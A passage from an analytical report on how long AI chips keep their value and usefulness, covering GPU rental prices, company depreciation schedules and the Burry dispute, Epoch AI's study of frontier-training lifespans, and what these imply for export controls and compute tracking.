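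By March 2026, however, the typical price of a one-year H100 contract had risen almost 40% from its October low, to $2.35, and chips for rent at short notice had sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes this to AI coding agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Memory shortages had also made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or dropped their expansion plans. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Duprey's *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May that rents had risen 20% for the H100 and 15% for the A100 since January. Nvidia benefits from saying so, but SemiAnalysis' contract survey also found that rents had risen.

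Ornn's H100 price rose another 22% in the month to 7 September. Rents for newer chips also rose between January and October, by 143% for the H200 and 111% for the B200, according to figures from the investment firm a16z cited in a Chinese technology report, 快科技's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026).

The measures sometimes disagree, so a yearly rate of decline based on any single index may be unreliable. The composite index hardly moved while contract prices were rising sharply, probably because it relies on posted prices, which providers seldom change. In the a16z data, H100 prices reached their low in the first quarter of 2026, about 23% below January, just when SemiAnalysis found contract prices rising. In October, the median advertised H100 price was $3.53, 79 cents more than customers of GPU-rental specialists were paying.

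Rental prices began to fall again in November. SpaceX, which rents out many Nvidia chips, cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to others at about $5, or 23% below the going rate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Ornn's index had fallen 16% for the H200 since early November and 24% for the B300 since mid-October. Even at the discounted rate, the H200s cost more than Ornn's September price for that chip.

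### Six years of the A100

The A100 has a longer history. Figures in circulation put its rent at $4.10 an hour in 2020 and $1.02 to $1.58 more recently, a decline of about 18% a year. That rate is consistent with a six-year period, which gives an annual decline of 15 to 21%. If the rent kept falling by 18% a year from 2026, it would reach a running cost of $0.40 an hour between 2031 and 2033, when the design will be eleven to thirteen years old. Even on this rather pessimistic path, the A100 would cover its running costs for longer than any cloud company's accounting life for it.

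But the starting and later prices come from different providers. The $4.10 appears to be the original list price at AWS, one of the more expensive clouds. The later range fits specialists and marketplaces, such as Thunder Compute at $1.09 and Vast.ai at $1.28. AWS now lists the A100 at $2.74, according to Soterra Labs' *Cloud GPU Pricing*, so its price has fallen by about 6.5% a year. That rate is also a poor basis for extrapolation, because list prices barely respond to the market. In late 2026, AWS was asking as much for an A100 as customers elsewhere were paying for an H100.

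A smooth decline of 18% a year also doesn't account for the 15% gain that Kress said the A100 made in five months.

Resale prices are less reliable than rents because sellers publish their asking prices but rarely the final sale prices. Used A100s sell for roughly $7,800 to $18,900 depending on version and condition, according to Hashrate Index. IntuitionLabs lists the smaller 40-gigabyte version at $7,800 refurbished and at least $10,000 new. If AI chips had lost 85 to 90% of their value within four years, as SpaceDaily claimed, that card would have cost about $1,500 by 2024.

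The higher price makes sense given rental rates. An A100 that earns $1.35 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run nets about $8,300 a year if rented continuously, enough to repay $7,800 in eleven months. The buyer still needs a server, a site and customers. Used H100 prices have swung more widely, from $50,000 when the chips were scarcest to steep discounts as supply grew.

### The case for rapid obsolescence

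Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton CITP, made the most careful case that old chips lose their value quickly. He was responding to Nvidia's claim that chips pass to less demanding owners and keep generating revenue. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) calls this the "value cascade" and divides it into three stages: two years of training, two years of answering users' requests in real time, and then batch work that can wait.

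Kshirsagar accepts the reasoning but doubts the quantities. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre hardware a year, and the market for second-hand chips was a fraction of that size. Most companies that use AI rent it from big clouds and have no use for H100s of their own. Anyone who buys the chips needs power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are largely the same firms that want to sell.

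Kshirsagar thinks timing makes this worse. A cascade works if each tier of buyers absorbs the old chips before the next wave arrives, but Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months. He compares this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30% of their value a year. Each new generation also does more work per watt, and he cites a Silicon Data estimate that Blackwell is roughly 25 times as efficient. He expected that once Blackwell was plentiful, running H100s in power-constrained data centres would become "untenable at any rental price".

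His evidence was rental prices in December 2025, when H100s went for $2.10 and A100s for $1.35. He concluded that both prices had fallen to operating cost plus a small margin.

That conclusion looks too strong even for the time. An H100 rented for $2.10 and cost $0.64 to run, which left a margin of about $1.46. Software, salespeople and idle hours reduced that margin, but owners were still earning well above their running costs. They were struggling to recover what they had paid for the hardware.

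The replies rest mainly on demand. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, relays three arguments from the research firm Alpine Macro, based on software gains and inference demand, both discussed above, and on demand from China. Alpine Macro called China's appetite for chips "insatiable" and expected the country's black market to keep buying them. SiliconANGLE expected chips to stay useful for about five years, a little less than the six years the largest cloud providers assumed.

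### What 2026 settled

The prediction that failed most clearly was that Blackwell would make the H100's value collapse. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had encouraged it in 2025 by saying of Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, "When Blackwells start shipping in volume, you couldn't even give Hoppers away." Blackwells did ship in volume, and a year later customers were struggling to find even 64 Hoppers to rent.

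Kshirsagar was right that efficiency favors newer chips but greatly overestimated the effect. In September 2026, a Blackwell chip rented for one and a half times as much per kilowatt as an H100. If it were worth 25 times as much per watt to the average customer, its rent per kilowatt would have been many times the H100's. The 25-fold gain presumably holds for particular workloads, such as running very large models on racks of tightly linked chips, but much of the demand is for other work.

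SiliconANGLE's five-year estimate was closer, but chips didn't follow the sequence of uses it predicted. SemiAnalysis found that H100s could still offer the best value for training, while inference on large models often ran best on the newest racks. In 2023, SemiAnalysis called CoreWeave's talk of eight-year lifecycles "utter nonsense", but CoreWeave has since signed the A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after that chip's launch.

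The argument about gluts is still open, because there was no glut for most of 2026. Kshirsagar said that a cascade breaks when new supply outruns demand, and November's price cuts are consistent with the start of that. JPMorgan expects shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to Parekh. Customers' willingness to pay is also in doubt. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that the price of using AI models fell sharply during the year while the cost of renting chips rose. AI companies can't sustain that indefinitely. Phillips also reports that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most.

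### When clouds and software drop a chip

Cloud providers eventually stop offering old chips. In 2023, Microsoft's Azure withdrew Nvidia's K80 (introduced in 2014) and P100 (2016), and in September 2025 it withdrew the V100 (2017). The chips still worked, but newer machines get more work out of the same space and power, so the withdrawals followed the replacement rule.

Nvidia ends software support for its chips at a similar age. CUDA, the toolkit programmers use to write software for Nvidia chips, dropped the K80 in version 12 (December 2022) and both the P100 and the V100 in version 13 (August 2025). Nvidia said it had no further improvements planned for the P100 and V100 designs. Those two chips also lack hardware for some of the compact number formats that newer AI models use.

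Chips keep working after they lose support. Older versions of CUDA still run, though new models and tools may need patching to run on them, and security fixes stop after a few more years. Commercial clouds have little reason to accept these drawbacks, but hobbyists accept them, and a government that had engineers but too few chips certainly would too. In October 2026, 快科技 found V100s still in demand for running mid-sized language models, with second-hand buyers paying about $200 more for versions with more memory.

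### Economic life depends on the replacement

In every retirement described so far, a better chip was available to replace the old one. If the replacement is unavailable or too expensive, the owner has less reason to retire the older chip. SemiAnalysis drew the same conclusion from the 2026 shortage, finding that higher rents lengthen a chip's economic life. The H100 hardware was the same in March 2026 as in October 2025, but customers had a harder time getting alternatives.

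Export controls can deliberately create this kind of shortage. In April 2026 a B300 server cost about $1 million in China, against $550,000 in the United States, and Miami Herald's *Nvidia's $1 million problem is getting worse in China* links the gap to export controls, a crackdown on smuggling and surging demand. If the replacement rule uses the Chinese price but keeps September's American rents, a new chip costs $1.91 per kilowatt per hour, which leaves the B200 earning $1.86, well below the H100's $2.56. An owner who was undecided at the American price should therefore keep the H100 at the Chinese price. Actual Chinese rents differ, but the higher server price fairly clearly favors keeping older chips.

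Under a complete ban with no smuggling, owners would have no new chips to compare with their old ones, so only the shutdown rule would apply. At a rent of $2.74 an hour, electricity would have to cost more than twenty times Epoch AI's figure before it used up an H100's income. Owners would therefore keep their chips until the hardware failed, and a forecast of a restricted country's stock should start from physical losses of perhaps 2% a year. American clouds retire a design after eight or nine years, but that is a poor guide to what such a country would do.

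A chip could still lose its economic value early if buyers could get substitutes that export controls don't cover, which Chinese manufacturers are trying to make. A slump in demand could have the same effect, even if no substitutes were available. The least efficient chips would be the first to earn less than they cost to run.

A control can also shorten the economic life of chips in the country that imposes it. In November 2026 new American rules stopped Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, and SemiAnalysis expected some of that hardware to end up in the United States. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that sellers soon faced a sudden glut. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese news-agency summary of that reporting, puts the fall in multi-year rents for some of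 the newest chips at 30 to 40% within weeks. It lists the controls as one cause, along with more expensive financing and delays in building data centres, and nobody has separated their effects. Because there are a limited number of sites with power, cheaper new chips give American owners a reason to retire old ones sooner. The controls give Chinese owners one more reason to keep theirs.

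## What do companies' depreciation schedules say about chip lifetimes?

Accounting rules require companies that own AI chips to forecast how long they will use them. These forecasts are public, and for the largest buyers they are mostly five or six years. They may not show how fast a stock of chips shrinks, because a company can change its forecast when nothing about its chips has changed, and the new forecast can raise or lower its reported profits by billions of dollars.

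### One chip, three schedules

A company pays for a chip when it buys it, but depreciation spreads the expense over the chip's accounting life. Most big buyers use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount each year. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, by the accounting professor Rajgopal (2026), uses the example of a $40,000 chip. If that chip is depreciated over six years, the straight-line charge is about $6,700 a year. Front-loaded methods charge more at the start. One of them adds up the numbers of the years (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21), then charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year (about $11,400), 5/21 in the second (about $9,500), and so on.

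| Year | Straight-line, three years | Straight-line, six years | Front-loaded, six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,333 | $6,667 | $11,429 |
| 2 | $13,333 | $6,667 | $9,524 |
| 3 | $13,333 | $6,667 | $7,619 |
| 4 | – | $6,667 | $5,714 |
| 5 | – | $6,667 | $3,810 |
| 6 | – | $6,667 | $1,905 |
| Book value after year 3 | $0 | $20,000 | $11,429 |

Each column adds up to $40,000, and only the timing differs. The timing matters a lot to a company that buys more chips every year.

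### Who picks the number

A company's managers choose the useful lives in its depreciation schedules. Microsoft (2026) lists these lives among its managers' estimates and warns that actual results may differ. An auditor can check what the company paid for its equipment, when it started using it, and whether it calculated the depreciation correctly. The auditor can also compare the chosen life with the company's past retirements and replacement plans, but nobody can yet check when a chip that arrived last month will be retired.

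A chip's accounting life also depends on how long its owner plans to keep it. If a company plans to sell a $40,000 chip for $20,000 after three years, it depreciates only the $20,000 it expects to lose, or $6,667 a year. A second company that plans to run the same chip for six years and then scrap it also charges $6,667 a year. The first company uses a three-year life and the second a six-year life, and both can be correct.

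Falling market prices don't automatically correct a schedule that is too long. Under American rules, as Rajgopal explains, a company writes equipment down only if the undiscounted cash it expects from using and disposing of the equipment is less than the book value. On the six-year straight-line schedule, the chip has a book value of $20,000 after three years. If the owner expects it to bring in $7,000 a year for three more years, or $21,000 in total, there is no write-down, even if a buyer would pay only $12,000. Companies usually run this test on groups of assets, so high earnings from some machines can offset low earnings from others.

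### Server lives at six companies

None of these companies lists AI chips separately in its depreciation schedule. They group accelerators with ordinary servers, and often with network equipment too. The current useful lives below, except Oracle's, come from *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026), a guide for investors that compares annual reports.

| Company | Server life | Latest change to server lives | Reason given |
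|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for a subset | Five to six in January 2024, then back to five for a subset in January 2025 | For the cut: faster technical change, particularly in AI |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Four to six in July 2022 | More efficient software and better technology |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Four to six in January 2023 | – |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most equipment to 5.5 in January 2025 | An internal assessment |
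| Oracle | Six years, as of fiscal 2025 | Five to six in June 2024 | – |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Five to six in January 2023 | – |

Amazon has revised its depreciation schedule most often. It extended the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. It attributed the 2022 change to improvements in its hardware, software and data-centre designs. According to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, the 2022 extension, which also covered network equipment, cut that year's depreciation by $3.6 billion, the 2024 extension cut that year's by $3.2 billion, and the partial reversal in 2025 added $1.4 billion.

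Amazon hasn't said which machines are in the subset, but the quarterly figures give a rough idea of its size. The extra depreciation rose from $217 million in the first quarter of 2025 to about $500 million in the fourth. Shortening the life of new equipment from six years to five adds a thirtieth of its cost to each year's depreciation (1/5 − 1/6), so $500 million a quarter would correspond to about $60 billion of equipment. That is around a third of the $172 billion of servers and network gear that Amazon (2026) reported at the end of the year. This is probably an overestimate, since older equipment adds more per dollar of original cost. The fast growth suggests that much of the subset is new AI hardware.

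Meta lengthened the useful life it assumes for its servers in the same month that Amazon shortened it for some of its own. The change reduced Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its profit by $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Schedules also differ among smaller firms that rent out the same kinds of Nvidia chips. CoreWeave uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four, according to SiliconANGLE. Chips from the same manufacturer are unlikely to last 50% longer at one company than at another, so most of that spread must come from business plans and from how cautious the managers are.

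*Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*, from PYMNTS, reports the main revision of 2026. From July, Microsoft depreciates its data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15. It did not change the lifetimes it uses for servers. The revision has little effect on Microsoft's operating profit, but it affects how the company classifies leases. A company treats a lease much like a purchase if it covers most of the building's life, and a 15-year lease now covers only 60% of that life instead of all of it. *Microsoft*, from techstock01's investment newsletter, explains that this lowered the company's forecast of 2026 capital spending from about $190 billion to $175 billion, although its underlying plans did not change.

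### Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the big technology companies of lengthening their depreciation schedules to inflate profits. He called the practice a common fraud and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that companies buying Nvidia's chips on a product cycle of two to three years should not be lengthening the assumed lives of their equipment.

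A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the companies buy P dollars of equipment at the start of each year and spread the cost over six years when three would be right. Each purchase is then undercharged by P × (1/3 − 1/6) a year. One year's purchases are affected in 2026, two years' in 2027 and three years' in 2028, so the total is

P × (1/3 − 1/6) × (1 + 2 + 3) = P

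Purchases of $176 billion a year would therefore produce Burry's figure, and the industry was spending about that much at the time. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* put eight companies' investment in AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion for 2025 and cited a McKinsey projection that about 60% of such money goes to computing hardware. If the true life is five years, the same purchases give a shortfall of only $35 billion. Spending has grown since then, so a true life of three years would now imply a larger shortfall than Burry's. Microsoft's additions to property and equipment, for example, rose from $65 billion to $116 billion in its latest fiscal year.

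Kshirsagar reached a similar view to Burry's a few weeks earlier. He put the useful life of AI chips at one to three years and argued that longer schedules give the big cloud companies a hidden subsidy. He reasoned that if Microsoft spends $40 billion a year on computing hardware that lasts three years, a six-year schedule cuts the reported annual cost from about $13 billion to $6.5 billion, which leaves room to offer AI services cheaply and lock in customers. But a schedule doesn't produce any cash, so it could help Microsoft only indirectly, for instance if investors saw the higher profits and supplied money on better terms. Kshirsagar's lifetime estimate also relied on the anonymous Google architect whose estimate the failure data contradict.

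The replies mostly concern how long chips stay useful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. SiliconANGLE, which estimates a useful life of about five years, calculated that a one-year change in useful life on a trillion dollars of chips would change operating profit by tens of billions. The events of 2026 favour the companies on useful life, since three-year-old H100s were earning more in the autumn than a year before. Nvidia's product cycle is the time between chip launches, and owners have kept using old designs through several launches.

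Burry could still be partly right about profits. Rajgopal points out that the accounting isn't proved correct just because old chips still work, since depreciation should ideally follow the value a chip delivers. If a chip delivers most of its value early, a front-loaded schedule fits better. In the table above, the front-loaded schedule charges $28,571 in the first three years and the straight-line schedule charges $20,000, although both assume a six-year life. Reported profits could therefore be too high during a period of rapid buying, even if every chip runs for six years. For a regulator, this would be a dispute about when companies record the expense, which doesn't affect how many chips exist.

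### Reasonable estimates, unhelpful rules

In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, an article on the investor website The Footnotes Analyst, Cooper (2026) defends the companies' estimates and criticises the rules instead. He argues that managers have reason to be realistic, because overestimating equipment's life eventually leads to higher charges or a loss on early retirement, either of which they have to explain to investors. Amazon took about $920 million of charges on equipment it decided to retire early, around the time it shortened its estimates of equipment life.

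This discipline works slowly. While a company is growing fast, depreciation charges on new equipment far exceed any correction on the old, and a manager may have changed jobs by the time the correction arrives. But Cooper is right that companies' use of different useful lives doesn't prove manipulation.

His first complaint is that American rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately. International rules do, if a part makes up a significant share of the cost. In an invented example, a $100,000 server has $70,000 of chips that last four years and $30,000 of other equipment that lasts ten. Annual depreciation would at first be $20,500 under separate schedules ($17,500 plus $3,000), compared with $16,667 under a single six-year schedule. Cooper thinks that early depreciation of AI infrastructure may well be too low for this reason, so he agrees with part of Burry's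 case without alleging fraud.

The second complaint is that when a company changes its estimate of a chip's life, it spreads the remaining book value over the new remaining life and doesn't correct earlier years. A $40,000 chip on a four-year schedule has a book value of $10,000 after three years. If the owner then extends its life to six years, the annual charge drops to $3,333, half of what it would have been on a six-year schedule from the start. Shortening a chip's life has the opposite effect, because the remaining years must also absorb what earlier years undercharged. Annual depreciation therefore reflects both current and past estimates, and an outsider can't infer a lifetime from it.

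### Counting Meta's chips from outside

Rajgopal tried to avoid relying on the schedules by reconstructing Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data, and he published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has disclosed more than its rivals about how many chips it has, and because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its accounts easier to read.

Any reconstruction of this kind requires applying the stock equation to each year's purchases. Meta's balance sheet has a single line for servers and network assets, so an outsider must assume much of the detail. But that line is enough to calculate a minimum share of new equipment. Meta had $98.0 billion of these assets, at original cost, at the end of 2025, up from $68.4 billion a year earlier. It must have added at least $29.6 billion during the year, or 30% of the year-end total, and more if it retired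 anything. The same calculation for Amazon gives at least 34%.

These fleets are too young for the companies' own records to confirm their forecasts. Even the oldest H100s can't reach Meta's estimated lifetime of 5.5 years before 2028. Until then, that estimate is an extrapolation from older and mostly simpler machines.

Even a good count of chips by age would not settle the accounting dispute. The depreciation schedule depends on what the chips earn inside Meta's business, and Rajgopal notes that outsiders cannot see this. Managers' own forecasts of these earnings tend to be optimistic. Many of the chips rank advertisements or do other work that has no outside price, and they earn money jointly with software, data and engineers. Resale prices are only a rough check, because a company that never sells its chips may value them quite differently.

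Lenders have less reason than managers to be optimistic about chip lifetimes, since they can lose money if a chip loses its value early. CoreWeave's large chip-backed loans of 2024 and 2025 gave it about five years to repay, one year less than the chip lifetime it uses in its accounts. Such long terms would be surprising if chips were worthless after two or three years. But the lenders also had a claim on payments from CoreWeave's customers under signed contracts, so the terms may reflect trust in those customers as much as trust in the hardware.

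### What a regulator would need instead

A chip's accounting life is a poor guide to how quickly chips are lost. If a country were cut off from new chips in 2026 and physically lost 2% of its chips a year, 89% would still be working in 2032. Treating a six-year depreciation schedule as a physical lifetime would imply that none were left. Amazon's accounts illustrate the difference, because its total for property and equipment at original cost includes assets that it has already depreciated to zero.

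Amazon said it shortened its depreciation schedule to five years because of the pace of technology, so the change isn't evidence that AI chips break sooner. Technological progress is a much weaker reason to retire chips where export controls block their replacements.

Write-offs are only slightly more informative. Amazon's $920 million charge equals about 0.8% of the original cost of its servers and network gear at the end of 2024. But the charge depends on how much book value the retired machines had left, so the share of machines retired could have been several times larger. The figure also doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary servers, or scrapped machines from resold ones.

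A regulator would learn much more from a yearly count, for each chip model and year of purchase, of how many chips a company started with, how many it added, and how many it lost to faults, to sales and to scrapping. If a company started the year with 100,000 H100s, scrapped 1,500 and sold 6,000, its own fleet shrank by 7.5% before new purchases, but only 1.5% of those chips left the world's stock. Rajgopal wants a similar fleet table for investors. Kshirsagar has proposed that AI projects with government support disclose their assumed hardware lives and replacement schedules. Those disclosures would show when owners plan to replace their chips, but an official tracking computing power would also need to know where the old chips went.

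## How long does a chip remain useful for training frontier models?

Most old AI chips are still around. Goedecke notes that in February 2026 the chief executive of AWS said the company had never retired an A100 server, although developers had apparently stopped using A100s for their largest training runs by then. Nvidia's chips seem to stop being useful for frontier training years before cloud companies retire them, and even longer before most of them break. This loss of usefulness for frontier training is also the kind of decay that matters most to anyone hoping to keep a rival from developing the most advanced AI.

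### Twelve retired designs

Nearly everything known about how long chips stay useful for training frontier models comes from one study. Epoch AI combined its databases of notable AI models and AI hardware. Excluding consumer graphics cards, it found 14 chip designs that had trained at least one frontier model, defined as one of the ten largest models when it was released.

A chip design used to train a frontier model last month may be used to train another next month, so Epoch AI counted a design as retired only after seven months without a new frontier model being trained on it, as with the A100. Twelve of the 14 designs had met this criterion.

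| Designs | Number retired | Median lifespan | Range | Frontier models per design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and later | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years | 9.3 |
| Before the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years | 2.1 |

Epoch AI gives more weight to the later group because large-scale industrial training began with the V100. But five designs is a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all five fell on the same side of the true median, so the full range of 2.3 to 4.5 years is only a 94% confidence interval for that median.

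The study's known flaws pull in different directions. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes lifespans look too long. OpenAI probably finished the main training of GPT-4.5 in September 2024 and released the model the following February. Missing data mostly has the opposite effect, since an unidentified model could turn out to be a later use of a chip that seemed retired. Epoch AI knew the chips behind 64 of 88 frontier models and judged that only nine of the other 24 could change its results. (Its write-up also gives a total of 149 frontier models, which is hard to square with the averages per design.)

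The retirement rule can also count a design as retired too early. Among the newer designs, one in twenty gaps between frontier models lasted longer than seven months. With about eight gaps per design, the rule would have made this mistake two or three times in the past. It also excludes the two designs still in use. If both outlast 3.9 years, the median for the newer group will rise, though to no more than 4.5 years.

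Epoch AI repeated the analysis for all notable models, including smaller ones. The median lifespan for newer designs fell to 2.1 years, because the wider group includes unpopular chips that developers soon dropped. But the longest lifespan rose to 6.5 years, so at least one design was used to train notable models for about two years longer than any design was used to train frontier models.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists no update to the study among its findings from mid-September to early December 2026. An update would be difficult because, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), there is little data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025. The H100 is the obvious chip to check, but outsiders can't tell whether it is still used to train frontier models. It reached the market in autumn 2022, so it would have passed the study's median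 lifespan around autumn 2026 and would pass the longest one in spring 2027.

### One training run on three generations of chips

Suppose a developer wants to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's, 5×10^26 FLOP, in 90 days, and its chips achieve 40% of their rated speed. The number of chips it needs is

chips = training FLOP / (seconds × rated FLOP per second × utilisation)

Nvidia rates the A100 at 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the developer needs

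5×10^26 / (7.776×10^6 × 3.12×10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 515,000 A100s

| Chip | Rated FLOP per second | Chips needed | Power of the chips | Power of the servers | Rent for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3.12×10^14 | 515,000 | 206 MW | 419 MW | $1.5 billion |
| H100 | 9.89×10^14 | 163,000 | 114 MW | 207 MW | $1.2 billion |
| B200 | 2.25×10^15 | 71,000 | 71 MW | 128 MW | $1.0 billion |

The power figures for the chips alone are Nvidia's ratings of 400, 700 and 1,000 watts. Servers need much more power per chip, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 812.5 watts per A100. The other server figures and the hourly rents ($1.35, $3.28 and $6.75) come from the discussion of economic value above. Epoch AI's speed for the GB200, the rack version of the B200, is about 11% higher, which would cut the chip count to about 64,000.

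At these rents, the A100 run costs about 44% more than the B200 run. The extra cost would be a serious disadvantage for a company with competitors but would matter little to a government that badly wants the model. The real gap would be wider, because a developer would struggle to find half a million A100s at the market rate and because the calculation favors the A100 in several ways.

### Why developers pass over working chips

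Power is one obstacle, because the A100 servers would draw about 290 megawatts more than the B200 servers. The extra energy would cost only about $60 million over the 90 days at the electricity price used earlier, but a site with that much spare power capacity is hard to find.

A chip's usefulness for training depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its speed. During training, the chips must hold all of the model's parameters (the numbers it learns) and several working values for each. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes. That would fill 200 of the larger, 80-gigabyte A100s before they stored any training data or intermediate results. Links matter because the chips exchange results at every step. A standard A100 server connects eight chips with fast links, while a GB200 rack connects 72. Spreading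 the same run over seven times as many chips leaves each one with less to calculate between exchanges, so it spends more of its time waiting.

A chip with weaker memory and links therefore achieves less of its rated speed. Denain and Wu (2026) allowed for this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* when they estimated costs on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, but they assumed only 15 to 35% utilisation for ordinary training because its memory and links are slower. If the A100s ran at 25% utilisation instead of 40%, the run would need 824,000 of them.

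The gap is wider for developers who train in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, as some now do. The B200 runs about twice as fast in this format as in 16-bit, and the A100 has no hardware for it. A developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit would need only about 36,000 B200s, one for every 14 A100s.

Larger clusters also stop more often. If GPU-related interruptions occurred at the rate per GPU that Meta recorded on its H100s, the A100 cluster would halt about every 11 minutes and the B200 cluster about every 80 minutes.

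A patient developer can partly overcome these constraints. Training for nine months instead of three would cut the requirement to about 172,000 A100s. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly acquired chips partway through a run, with some engineering effort, so they don't need the full number on the first day. Developers can also mix chip designs, as they did for four of the models in the lifespan study. The main drawback of these approaches is delay, which is why commercial developers avoid them.

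### Most research compute goes elsewhere

A chip no longer used in the largest training runs may still help develop frontier models. The final run, which produces the model a company releases, is a small part of the work. The company first runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic training data and trains models that it never releases.

Epoch AI used press reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving users. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released made up 9.6% of the R&D spending. They also examined Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though MiniMax's share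 falls to about 12% without its video models.

These figures are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the actual calculations, because experiments lose more chip time to debugging, failed jobs and waiting. With only three companies and wide error bars, the differences between companies don't mean much. But the OpenAI estimate would have to be very wrong for final runs to be the main use of its research compute.

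OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic still leans towards research. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Together, these figures suggest that the frontier lifespan applies to only a small share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15% of all operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If half of that went to R&D and final runs again took about a tenth of the R&D share, OpenAI's final runs used less than 1% of the world's AI compute.

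Many of the other jobs are small enough for older chips. An experiment that needs 500 chips, for example, isn't subject to the limits of a 500,000-chip cluster. Older chips may also work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Much of that work is running the model to produce attempts, which separate groups of chips can do in parallel. Some final training may therefore suit older hardware better than the A100 example implies.

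Some evidence suggests that leading developers keep older chips. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so a chip stays in its fleet for several years while newer ones arrive. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across several clouds, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Neither company has published which chips do which jobs, though OpenAI says that frontier training, high-volume inference and always-on agents need different hardware.

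The clearest example is Colossus 1, the older of two large data centres that xAI built in Memphis. In 2026 xAI could spare the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and decided to rent it to Anthropic while expanding Colossus 2. Anthropic was so short of compute that it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025.

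### Three meanings of "frontier-capable"

"Frontier-capable" can mean that a stock of chips is able to train the largest current model, to run one, or to reach some fixed level of dangerous capability. Policy debates often treat these abilities as a single property that a chip has or lacks, but age affects them very differently.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year. If that continues, a cluster that can match today's largest run in 90 days would need nine months to match the largest run eight to ten months from now. Epoch AI thinks nine months is about the longest a run can last and still make economic sense. A fixed cluster therefore becomes too slow to train the largest models within a year, even if none of its chips fail.

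That is much shorter than the 3.9-year median because the median is for a chip design, not a particular set of chips. If the largest training run grows fourfold each year, it becomes more than 200 times larger over 3.9 years. A design can keep up for a while if developers buy more of the chips and build bigger clusters. It also only has to train one of the ten largest models, not the very largest. A country that can't buy more chips can't expand its clusters this way, so the 3.9-year median greatly overestimates how long its existing chips could stay at the frontier.

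How long a chip remains useful for frontier training depends on how quickly other developers increase the size of their training runs. If the largest runs stopped growing, because of a treaty or because the money ran out, the same A100s could keep training frontier models for as long as enough of them worked. The amount of compute used in training is also an imperfect measure of a model's quality. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so a developer with smaller runs can still produce a better model.

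**Running a current model** takes far less hardware than training one. If each parameter takes up one byte, a trillion-parameter model occupies one terabyte. Two A100 servers have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and leave some for users' requests. Newer models may be bigger, but an owner with thousands of old servers has enough memory for much larger ones.

Old chips run models slowly and expensively. Inference depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, and both have improved quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6 times. H100-equivalents, which measure only computing speed, therefore probably overstate what old chips can do for users. This weakness affects how many copies of a model an owner can run, which may matter a great deal for economic or military power.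 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open models. A country with 1% of that memory could still run at least 330,000 of the frontier agents, if it had the models.

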